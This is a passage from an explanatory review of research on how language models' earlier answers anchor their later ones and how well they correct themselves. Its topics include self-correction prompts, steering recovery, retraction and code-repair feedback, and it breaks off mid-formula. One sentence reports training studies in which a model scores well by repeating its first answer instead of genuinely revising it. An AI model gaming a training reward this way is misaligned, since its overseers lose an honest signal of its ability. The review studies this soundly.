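When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, it changed the answer 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). The visible answer had an effect only when Gemma was told it was its own, whereas in Gumaan's tests the presence of the words explained most of the effect. The results differ possibly because both options were already in the question, so repeating one gave it less of an advantage than repeating a whole tool call would. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept visible answers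 more often than hidden ones, so this preference is not limited to small models.

### A history of wrong answers

Earlier answers can also affect a model's answers to different questions. The forum post *Research Report* describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 Turbo completed simple statements such as "Apples are (red/blue)". Before each test question, the transcript contained between zero and ten other questions, with wrong answers presented as the model's own. The experimenter tried ten versions of the system prompt and ran each combination of prompt and number of wrong answers above zero 100 times.

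With most system prompts, one or two earlier wrong answers made little difference to the error rate. It then rose steadily, reaching about 70% after ten wrong answers. With an instruction to be as accurate as it had been before, the model's error rate exceeded 90% after only four. Describing the model as highly intelligent, with an IQ of up to 1,000, did not significantly change how fast the error rate rose.

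The first version of *Research Report* had found a much smaller effect, such as a fall in accuracy from 100% to 86%, but a bug had labelled the earlier answers as system messages instead of the model's own replies. A follow-up post, *I was wrong, simulator theory is real*, points out that the model had therefore seen strange system messages but no wrong answers of its own. The bug was accidentally another test of labels, and the result agrees with Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model's own answers have a special influence.

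Ten wrong answers in a row look like a game in which the player is supposed to answer incorrectly, and continuing the game is a reasonable response. GPT-3.5 almost certainly had not come to think that apples are blue. In ordinary conversations, mistakes are usually less obvious and mixed with right answers, so they are much weaker evidence of such a game. The experiment also used only one old model, and an earlier study by Burns, Ye and colleagues found most models robust to wrong answers in the context.

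### Writing an essay and changing an opinion

An essay the model wrote earlier, and not only a factual answer, can affect its next answer. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or about the normal distribution in statistics, and then rate Putin's leadership. They told the model to use its broad knowledge and ignore the essay. In 150 conversations, its ratings were about one standard deviation higher after a favourable essay, and about one standard deviation lower after a critical essay, than after the statistics essay.

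GPT-4o had written the arguments itself, so they gave it no new information about Putin. The researchers considered the simple explanation that positive text in the context makes more positive text likely. But they also saw a resemblance to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their opinions. People who argue for a position they oppose often move towards it, especially if they believe they chose to argue for it.

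In a second study with 900 conversations, the researchers either ordered the model to write a particular essay or told it that it could choose freely, while adding that one kind would be more useful. Compared with the statistics essay, the ratings changed as follows, in standard deviations:

| Essay | Ordered | "Free" choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | +0.95 | +1.24 |
| Against Putin | −0.81 | −1.09 |

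About three-quarters of the effect therefore appeared even when the model had no choice. Lehr and colleagues acknowledge that this is unusual in studies of people and may reflect the simpler effect of context. They argue that the remaining difference resembles human dissonance and suggests a "functional analog" of a self. Differences in essay quality, as rated by Claude 3.5, did not explain the effect of choice.

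Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study, except that the user supplied the essay in some conversations. The model's ratings still moved toward the essay's position, whoever had written it, so the shift can occur without the model writing or choosing anything. This result is hard to reconcile with dissonance as the main cause, although an essay from a user could contain new evidence.

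The experiment did not vary choice, so it does not explain the extra quarter. Cummins and colleagues see no evidence that it is more than prompt sensitivity, and the order and the offer of a choice were indeed worded differently. In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues deny treating the model as human and say that new data refute the objection. They maintain that GPT-4o mimics dissonance but do not claim that it is sentient.

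Researchers could separate the effect of choice from the effect of wording by writing several versions of both instructions. If offering a choice produced larger shifts than giving an order in nearly all versions, the particular wording would be an unlikely explanation. This would still not show that the model has a self, because the model could have learned from human writing that people tend to stand by what they chose to say.

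## Checking an answer without new information

Giving an answer often makes a model more likely to give the same answer again, so a request to check the answer works against that tendency. In intrinsic self-correction, the model gets only an instruction such as "Please check each step".

Checking has three parts: the model detects that something is wrong, locates the mistake and repairs it. If each part depends on the one before,

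recovery rate = P(detects the error) × P(locates it, once detected) × P(repairs it, once located).

A model that managed these 60%, 80% and 70% of the time would fix about 34% of its wrong answers. It would also find imaginary errors in some right answers and make them wrong. It follows from Zhang's formula for the change in accuracy that checking helps only if

recovery rate ÷ harm rate > accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy).

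If a model starts at 50% accuracy, checking its answers raises accuracy whenever the recovery rate is higher than the harm rate. At 90%, the recovery rate must be more than nine times the harm rate, so a model that fixes 34% of its wrong answers improves only if it changes at most 3.7% of its right answers to wrong ones.

### Why a second look can help

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asks why, if a model can correct an answer, it didn't give the right one in the first place.

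One possible reply is that checking can be easier than solving. In a satisfiability problem (SAT), the task is to make a logical formula true by setting each variable to true or false. A short example is

(A or B) and (not A or C) and (not B or not C).

Setting all three variables to true fails because the last bracket is false, but setting A and C to true and B to false works. Checking a setting takes one pass through the brackets, however long the formula is, while finding one that works can mean searching up to 1,048,576 settings for a formula with 20 variables. A model that has picked a wrong setting can therefore find the false bracket fairly easily, which shows both that the setting is wrong and where it fails.

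Another reply is that a second look adds computation. The network does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so it does more when it writes more text. An answer can improve for this reason even if the model never detects a mistake. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared many correction methods. On school arithmetic, the models' average accuracy was 86.5% with a plain prompt, 92.2% when they wrote questions about their answer, answered them and revised it, and 92.0% when they simply reasoned step by step, with no check.

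### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, then review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. In another version, which followed earlier studies, they checked each answer against the answer key and stopped once an answer was right.

| Model and questions | First answer | After two rounds of checking | Checking that stops at the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
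| GPT-3.5, school arithmetic | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school arithmetic | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Accuracy fell in every case unless the researchers used the answer key. With the key, they re-asked only the failed questions, so being asked again meant that the previous answer was wrong. The common-sense questions were multiple-choice with five options, so after a wrong first answer, two different random guesses from the other four would include the right one half the time. That alone would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%.

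Huang and colleagues also doubted earlier gains because the studies had not compared them with results from the same number of independent replies. When three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's arithmetic for two rounds, they used nine replies and reached 83.0% accuracy. A majority vote among nine independent replies reached 88.2%.

Self-correction can also appear to help because the first prompt described the task poorly. Earlier researchers reported that self-correction raised the score on one writing task from 44% to 67%, but their correction prompt described the task more fully than their original prompt did. With a better description in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

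An instruction can have a similar effect on moral language. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeatedly told a model to avoid things like stereotypes and toxic language. Its replies improved, then levelled off within six rounds on average. In tests on a small model, Zephyr 7B, an immoral instruction immediately moved an internal measure of toxicity the other way, even after several moral ones. On the stereotype task, performance peaked in the first round, when the instruction came with the original question and there was no earlier answer to correct, so the instruction itself seems to have caused the change.

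### Where checking works now

Newer models do better, but the benefit depends heavily on the task. Stav and colleagues had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. In the table, BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
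| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

(Gemini Pro was Gemini 3 Pro for the first two tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro for the last.)

On SAT, checking removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Mistral Large changed 32.5% of all its answers from wrong to right and only 2.1% from right to wrong. Random draws would not explain this imbalance, so the model must have used something about its first answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 11.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong, and it answered only 2.5% of the questions correctly both times, which looks much more like answering again from scratch.

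Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easily answers to each BBEH task could be checked. These ratings correlated with the average gain from revision at 0.65, while ratings of how much reasoning a task needed correlated with it at 0.54. Some of the gains on BBEH may therefore come from extra reasoning. The models wrote a critique and a second solution, and no comparison group wrote as much without checking. Extra reasoning explains the SAT results less well, since the models hardly ever replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

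Checking can lower performance on tasks without a clear right answer. In the word game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to help a partner guess certain words. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

The effect of correction without outside help also depends on the method. In experiments by Tie and colleagues, the change in average accuracy on school arithmetic ranged from −18.8 to +5.8 points across methods. The largest gain was on GPQA, where one method raised accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7%. But the starting score was below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's usual four-option questions, so the plain prompt may have caused problems that had little to do with science. Each test also used only about 100 questions.

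### Do stronger models fix fewer of their mistakes?

Gemini Pro gained little in most of Stav and colleagues' tests, partly because it had fewer errors to fix. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, makes a stronger claim, that better models also fix a smaller share of the errors they do make. Li calls this the "accuracy-correction paradox". Three older models solved 500 of the harder school arithmetic problems in a standard test, then tried to correct their wrong answers:

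| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Recognised as wrong | Corrected in one try | Corrected within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 67.9% |

Li's explanation is that stronger models make "deeper" errors. By the models' own classification, 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes were calculation errors, whereas 77% of DeepSeek's came from misreading the problem or reasoning badly about it. A model can easily repeat a calculation, but if it misread the problem, it may misread it again.

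The evidence for the paradox after a single try is weak. DeepSeek corrected 5 of its 30 errors, and three more corrections would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's rate, 6% to 35%, includes the rates of both other models. The gap after three rounds is much harder to attribute to chance. It could still come from selection, because a model that solves 94% of the problems has only the hardest ones left to correct, and the answer key may be wrong for a few of those.

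Claude detected only 15 of its 148 errors when asked whether its solution was correct, yet it corrected 43. At least 28 of the errors it corrected were therefore ones it had not detected in the separate test. Multiplying the chances of detecting, locating and repairing an error cannot describe such a model. It seems to have solved the problems again and happened to get better results.

A high detection rate is also hard to interpret, because Li tested detection only on wrong answers. A model that marked every answer as wrong would score 100%.

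Li then had each model locate the error and gave it that location as a hint. The hint reduced GPT-3.5's correction rate from 26.8% to 15.5% and Claude's from 29.1% to 12.8%. DeepSeek's rose from 16.7% to 26.7%, although Li writes that hints hurt all three. Because the locations came from the models, some were probably wrong and directed the revision to the wrong step.

### The blind spot and the word "Wait"

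Li's models had to be told to check their answers. Without such an instruction, models often correct an error in the user's message but miss the same error in their own reply, a blind spot that Tsui measured. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3% on average, which would bring it from 64.5% down to about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less.

Adding "Wait" had about as large an effect as turning on a model's reasoning mode. With reasoning off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer in 11.7% of cases where an error had been planted in its reply. The rate was 86.8% with "Wait" added and 84.3% with reasoning on.

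Tsui takes this as evidence of a latent ability. "Wait" contains no information about the error or the right answer, so whatever the model uses to find the right answer must already be in its weights or in the rest of the context. Most of the problems also had a specific number as the answer, so a model could not get them right just by changing its answer.

The alternative explanation is that "Wait" makes a correction the likely continuation, because in ordinary text someone who states a result and then writes "Wait" has usually noticed a problem. Both explanations can be true, since the model can still need real ability to complete a correction that the word made likely. But "Wait" also helps the model by signaling that something is wrong, and this signal was always correct in Tsui's tests because every answer contained an error. To test whether the model can detect errors for itself, a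 tester would have to add "Wait" after right answers as well and count how many the model abandons.

Training data may explain the blind spot. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "Hmm" in several collections of training examples. The typical example contained none in ordinary instruction data, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections, the model's blind spot shrank by 76%. Most of the examples were not mathematical but the tests were, so self-correction apparently carried over from other subjects to math.

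In two small models, Tsui also averaged the difference between the hidden states after the model's own errors and after the user's errors. This gave a direction associated with who made the statement. Shifting the hidden state towards the user's side made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden state in this direction, so there seem to be at least two ways to trigger a correction.

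Telling a model to distrust its own reasoning works less well. When Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 72B to audit its reasoning, it explicitly rejected a planted arithmetic error in 16.7% of cases. The rate fell to 3.3% when the prompt warned that previous thoughts might contain errors, since a general warning gives the model no particular claim to reject. The rate rose to 70% when the same claim also appeared as a stored memory. When the error appeared only in its reasoning, the model mostly recalculated the right answer under both prompts without mentioning the error.

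Some of the asymmetry affects final answers. Chen and colleagues planted wrong claims in problems that the same model had solved correctly. The model adopted the claim about 83% of the time when it was in the model's own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when it came from outside. When the model was told to treat the stored memory as true and not verify it, the 3.3% rose to 70%.

### Training a model to correct itself

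*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on examples of successful corrections helps a model correct itself, using Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics. Before the training, asking the model to correct its answers lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. Training on its own successful corrections made the drop slightly larger. After training on pairs of wrong and right solutions, asking for a correction raised accuracy by 1.8 points. When the researchers added pairs in which both solutions were right, to discourage needless changes, the second attempt neither fixed nor spoiled any answers.

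Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. One is that the training examples contain mistakes the model made before training, and its mistakes change as it learns. During one run, it became better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting its new ones. The other is that a model can do well in training by giving its best answer first and then repeating it with few or no edits.

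Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning instead. The model makes both attempts itself, and a program calculates a reward by comparing them with the right answer. The first stage of training improves the second attempt but keeps the first close to what the original model would have written, so the model cannot succeed just by answering better the first time. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement between them. The program is needed only during training, so afterwards the model has to decide for itself whether to change its answer.

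Training with SCoRe improved the change in score between the first and second attempts by 15.6 points on the mathematics test and 9.1 points on a programming test. In mathematics, the original model's score fell by 11.2 points on the second attempt, so the trained model's score rose by only about 4.4.

Current reasoning models usually learn to correct themselves within a single reply. Their training rewards attempts that recover from the model's own mistakes, so the training can still target those mistakes as they change. On Tsui's tests, reasoning models had a small blind spot, and some corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's. But a model with a small blind spot can still miss many errors. A version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had almost no blind spot on one set of realistic errors, yet it recovered from only about 49% of them, whether they were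 its own or the user's.

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, and inserting mistakes into correct solutions and training a model to fix them would take less. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using three models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four errors, each followed by a statement that it was wrong and then the right step. The researchers did not train the models to produce the errors.

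The models became good at catching inserted errors but not natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of inserted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of those made by a version of the same model trained on clean solutions. For Gemma 3 in multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%. Accuracy in multiplication rose by less than 5 points. In Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third.

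The inserted errors differed from natural ones in where they occurred. The program inserted errors at random, including at steps that the model would normally get right. A natural error occurs where the model's own calculation goes wrong, and repeating that calculation may give the same result. How the errors looked does not fully explain the difference, because the program could produce exactly the same wrong step for at least 95% of a sample of natural errors in multiplication. Difficulty in checking cannot be the whole explanation either, because Sudoku moves are easy to check against the rules.

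When and how much a model is trained on corrections may also matter. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained models on computer-generated mathematics problems that included mistakes followed immediately by corrections. These models were more accurate than models trained on the same number of tokens without mistakes. They rarely made such errors themselves, even when about half of the steps in the training data had an inserted error. Models pretrained only on correct solutions showed no significant improvement when the corrections were added later through light fine-tuning, which trains relatively few parameters. Retraining all the parameters did help, given enough examples.

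The common kind of mistake in Ye and colleagues' problems was to calculate a quantity before working out everything it depended on. Models may learn to recognise this more easily than a wrong digit in a multiplication. Ye and colleagues' result therefore doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues', but it shows that inserted errors can be useful under some conditions. It doesn't settle whether training on such errors should count as learning to correct oneself.

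### Does reconsidering change the answer?

Reasoning models often write things like "Wait, let me check that" before they answer. This text might cause the answer to change, or it might only accompany a change that would have happened anyway.

The best evidence that the text a model writes affects its answer comes from adding or removing that text while the weights stay the same. In Tsui's experiment with Qwen3-14B, one added word and the text that followed it were enough to overcome most of the planted errors. Without the extra text, the model usually kept the error. In these cases, at least, the answer depended on what the model wrote after the error.

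But a model can point out errors more often without answering correctly more often. In the relabelling test by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B rejected the wrong claim much more often, yet the share of right final answers changed by no more than 17 percentage points in either direction. Each test had only 30 problems, so chance could explain differences of that size. The model's right answers therefore did not result from its saying that the claim was wrong.

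A model can also announce a mistake without correcting it, and announcing mistakes is apparently easier to learn than correcting them. After Wu and colleagues' training, Qwen2.5 declared a mistake after 78% of natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40%. When it failed to correct an error, it repeated the same error a quarter of the time.

A model's internal state sometimes contains information about an error before any text mentions it. Ye and colleagues pretrained a model on correct solutions, then adjusted a small number of its weights so that it would report mistakes. It detected more than 99% of them, and because the adjustment was so small, most of the necessary information must already have been in the model. Reconsidering might therefore start with an internal signal, though the model may still need to write text to turn that signal into a new answer.

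Chen and colleagues point to earlier studies in which the stated reasoning did not match what the answer really depended on. Qwen3-4B's preference also became stable shortly before it stated its verdict, so some reconsideration could come too late to affect the answer. Neither result means that all such text has no effect, since the earlier reasoning may have produced the preference. A more direct test would take passages that a reasoning model wrote spontaneously, delete the reconsideration from some copies, and compare the final answers over many runs. The experiments with planted errors cannot replace this test, because planted errors are often more obvious than natural ones.

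### Recovery from artificial steering

Researchers can also cause an error inside the network without changing the prompt. Steering means adding a fixed set of numbers to the hidden state at every token, which pushes the output towards a chosen topic. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards topics unrelated to the question. In one example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a much better explanation of probability.

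Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of nearly 5,000 steered replies, while the four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, the 70B model never restarted in 7,892 replies. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so the model may have recovered silently in other cases.

The off-topic text was enough to trigger a correction, so the model need not have detected interference with its internal state. The researchers took the beginnings of replies in which the steered model had recovered and gave them to the same model without steering. It corrected itself more often, in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases compared with 2% to 3% in a matched test with steering. Its attempts also succeeded more often, about 95% of the time compared with about 50% under steering.

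The text after the restart is harder to explain, because the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues scored how relevant the rest of the reply was under three conditions. Steered text scored 8.7 with no earlier on-topic text and 30.4 when it followed an ordinary on-topic passage. The model's own text after a correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for 21.8 of the 45.8 points gained, or about half.

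The researchers suggest that the correction itself may provide a better context or activate some internal mechanism. Selection is another possible explanation. They count a recovery only if the second attempt is better than the first, so a sample of recoveries is likely to contain unusually good continuations.

Some evidence suggests that processes inside the model contribute to recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues identified 26 internal features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic replies. Setting these features to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while setting random features to zero did not reduce it. Most recoveries still occurred, so the 26 features are at most part of the mechanism.

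It was easier to make models attempt corrections than to make the corrections better. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of replies in which it restarted from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the success rate per attempt stayed about the same. Training Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction had a similar effect.

### Admitting a mistake

A model can also admit that an answer is wrong without supplying a better one. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, call this retraction. They asked three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where she was born. They kept only the wrong answers that contradicted the model's separate replies, then put each answer back into the conversation and let the model continue.

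| Model | Wrong answers retracted: profession and birthplace | Wrong answers retracted: children of named parents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

These models had the information they needed to reject the answers but usually didn't use it. To find out why, Yang and Jia trained simple classifiers on the models' hidden states to distinguish right from wrong answers to other questions. The classifiers rated wrong answers as right when the model did not retract them, and as wrong when it did. A model that could state where Hillary Clinton was born in a separate conversation evidently did not necessarily use this fact when it had just named her.

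This internal signal also affected whether the models retracted their answers. Shifting the hidden state towards "wrong" made them retract more than 70% of all their answers, and shifting it towards "right" reduced retractions to almost none. The shift worked partly by changing whether the model continued writing after an answer. Without the shift, Llama stopped immediately after 74% of its answers to the profession and birthplace questions, so it could not retract them.

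Adding the word "is" after the answer prevented this. It raised the share of wrong answers that Llama retracted on those questions from about 26% to 57%, and only slightly raised the share of retractions that were mistaken. It made almost no difference on the questions about parents. Unlike "Wait", "is" doesn't suggest that anything is wrong, so this is better evidence that models sometimes fail to correct an error simply because they stop writing.

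Adding "is" and shifting the signal towards "wrong" made Llama retract 97% of its wrong answers, but half of the answers it retracted were right. The shift made the model more likely to retract any answer, right or wrong. Ordinary training on examples of good retractions improved the signal itself, so the model retracted more wrong answers while keeping right ones.

A model's explanation of its mistake can sound more competent than the judgement it explains. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three short handwritten answers about happiness, by people aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked which person had written each. The 17-year-old's answer was unusually formal, and the 45-year-old's was casual and mentioned hockey tickets. After most sessions, Lee revealed the correct ages and asked the model to explain its choices.

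| Model | Accuracy with no background information | Average stated confidence | Explanations that mentioned stereotyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 14% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 60% |

Random matching would give 33%. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping far more often than any other model, in 68 of 114 explanations, yet it was the least accurate and the most confident. A model that makes more mistakes has more to criticise, but Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o also did badly and rarely used the word. Lee counted only the word, so some uses may not have been self-criticism.

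DeepSeek explained its mistakes only after Lee had supplied the right answers, so it did not detect them itself. The explanations also could not have improved its later choices, because each session was separate. To find out whether such explanations are useful, Lee suggests presenting the texts again in a new order within the same conversation. New texts would be a stricter test, because with the same texts the model could copy the ages it had just been given.

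## Revising after error messages, failed tests and criticism

When a model's program fails a test, developers usually show the model the program and the error message and ask for a correction. The message contains information that a plain request to check the answer lacks. Success rates rise after such feedback, but they would also rise if the model just tried again, so measuring how much the message helps requires comparing revisions made with it to new attempts made without it.

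Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, made this comparison with three Qwen2.5-Coder models on 378 short Python problems. Each model first wrote one program per problem under greedy decoding. If the program failed, the model got up to eight more attempts at a temperature of 0.8, stopping as soon as one passed. For blind retries, the prompt contained only the original problem. The other three conditions added the failed program to the prompt, along with a bare notice that it was wrong (a placebo), the test output, or the test output and an instruction to explain the failure before rewriting.

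| Problems solved | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Blind retries | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Failed program and bare notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Failed program, test output and reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Compared with the first attempt alone, test output seems to have helped the 1.5B model by 12.2 percentage points. But blind retries helped it by 18.3 points, so it did 6.1 points worse with the feedback than without it. The apparent gain breaks down as follows:

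12.2 = 18.3 (more attempts) − 6.1 (seeing the failed program) + 0.0 (test output).

The test output improved on the placebo's result by 2.6 points for the 3B model and 0.8 points for the 7B model, differences that chance could explain. For the 7B model, chance could also explain the difference between blind retries and the best condition.

Stopping at the first success raised all the scores, but the kinds of retry can still be compared fairly because each allowed the same number of attempts. Blind retries also used the fewest tokens. The 1.5B model wrote 63,000 with them, 129,000 with test output and 345,000 with reflection.

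### Anchoring

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring: a model shown its failed program tends to make small edits to it instead of trying a different approach, as it can when it starts afresh. Verma compared the text of consecutive attempts and found that 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt when the failed program was in the prompt, compared with 2% to 14% of blind retries. This resembles the copying of failed tool calls. Asking the model for a written explanation first reduced near-identical retries by about a third, but never produced a clear advantage over blind retries.

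The harm seems to come from the model's own failed attempt rather than from the longer prompt, which might have distracted such small models. Verma checked this by adding two solved problems to the prompt, which had no measurable effect.

Verma found the same harm in another model family, DeepSeek-Coder, where the 1.3B model scored 13.8 points lower with the placebo than with blind retries, and the 6.7B model scored 4.5 points lower. Across six configurations, the loss shrank as first-attempt accuracy rose, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma's explanation is that anchoring to a bad program does more harm than anchoring to a nearly correct one.

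Part of that correlation arises because a better model has fewer failed programs to repair and so can lose less. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B failed 80% of the problems at first and Qwen's 3B model failed 40%, but both lost about 17% as a share of those failures. Qwen's 7B model lost only about 6%, so stronger models may well lose a smaller share, but the trend is weaker than the correlation suggests.

### Facts, placebos and diagnoses

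The content of feedback played a larger role in İşcan's placebo-controlled experiment, published a month earlier. İşcan tested small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, on 290 cases in which all eight of a model's earlier programs had failed. Each model got four new attempts per case under each condition. A program counted as a success only if it also passed tests that never appeared in any prompt.

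| Added to the original problem | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program and facts from the tests | 26 |
| Facts from the tests only | 15 |
| Failed program and generic remarks (placebo) | 11 |
| Failed program only | 8 |

With the failed program in the prompt, real facts led to 15 more solved cases than the placebo did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But this only brought the success rate back to that of blind resampling, so the facts apparently just offset the harm of showing the failed program.

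Verma and İşcan agree that showing a small model its own failed program is harmful, but disagree about whether test results help. The feedback may explain part of the difference, because İşcan's prompts listed up to six failed tests with their expected results. The effect may also be fragile, since the advantage of facts over the placebo reversed in a smaller sample of 60 other cases.

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), a follow-up, found no advantage from the content of the added information. On 40 hard cases, the model solved 10 when prompts included information about error patterns and 12 when they included a placebo of the same form. İşcan also trained the information into the model through an adapter, a small set of added weights. The model solved 8 cases with this adapter, the same number as without it, and 10 with an adapter trained on errors matched with the wrong tasks. These numbers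 are too small to show that content and placebo are equally good, and they count only visible tests.

By contrast, Wu, Yu and Yin (2026), in *Closed-Loop Knowledge Dynamics*, describe a case where the result depended on the content of the feedback. They had a model revise its code for ten rounds without feedback from hidden tests, until it settled on a program that still failed some of them. They did this five times for each of two real bugs. For one bug, which concerned escaped spaces at the end of file patterns, the model settled on programs that passed 40% of the hidden tests. Further revision without feedback, with generic feedback or with mismatched feedback left every run at 40%. An error report raised the average to 52%, but the results ranged from a worse program to a complete repair. A diagnosis of the root cause led to a complete repair in all five runs.

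On the other bug, an error report raised the pass rate from 14% to 47%, while generic feedback changed the code considerably but fixed nothing. Wu and colleagues selected these bugs partly because targeted feedback made an informative difference, so the results show that the content of feedback can matter, but not how often it does. A root-cause diagnosis also gives the model much of what it would have to work out itself in self-correction.

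### Feedback written by a model

Many systems have a model write the criticism. Cupiał and colleagues tested thirteen open models with 1 to 120 billion weights, each both as a "student" that solved problems and as a "teacher" that commented on failed attempts. A student had up to ten attempts. The table gives the average gain over the first attempt, in percentage points:

| Task | Unguided retry | Self-written feedback | Best teacher for each student |
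|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH) | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Competitive programming (Codeforces) | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Language puzzles (BBEH Linguini) | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

On Omni-MATH, retrying without feedback also produced more than half of the gain seen with the best teacher. Self-written feedback added 4 points to that gain, and the best teacher's feedback added 16.2. The best-teacher scores in the last column are slightly too favourable, because the researchers chose each student's best teacher after seeing the results. Anchoring may have held back the unguided retries, since they were not fresh attempts.

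The choice of student model explained between 77.1% and 96.5% of the variation in gains, depending on the task, while the choice of teacher explained between 1.3% and 12.4%. One reason is that advice helps only a model that can carry it out. On the grid puzzles, Llama 3.2 1B gained 0.8 points even with its best teacher, while Qwen3.5-27B gained 63.3.

But these percentages partly reflect what a student gains by retrying, not just its ability to use feedback. Qwen3.5-27B went from about 12% to 62% on Omni-MATH with no feedback. Its low first score suggests that many of its first answers had the wrong format or hit the length limit. A student that recovers from this kind of failure will show a large gain with any teacher.

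Subtracting the result of unguided retries changes the ranking of students. On Omni-MATH, Llama 3.1 8B reached 24.6% without feedback and 51.8% with its best teacher, whereas GPT-OSS-120B reached 67.8% and 69.7%. The weaker model benefited much more, presumably because the teacher could supply mathematics that it lacked. For a given student on Omni-MATH, results with the best and worst teachers differed by 15.8 points on average. When Cupiał and colleagues compared pairs of teachers, the weaker solver was the better teacher in roughly 30% to 40% of cases.

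### Pass@K and Seq@K

The repair experiments on small models may say little about leading ones. Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seq@K*, tested 16 mostly larger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and compared Pass@K, which allows K independent attempts, with Seq@K, the chance of success within K attempts when the model sees its earlier attempts and receives feedback after each failure. For a single task,

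Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Seq@K = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K),

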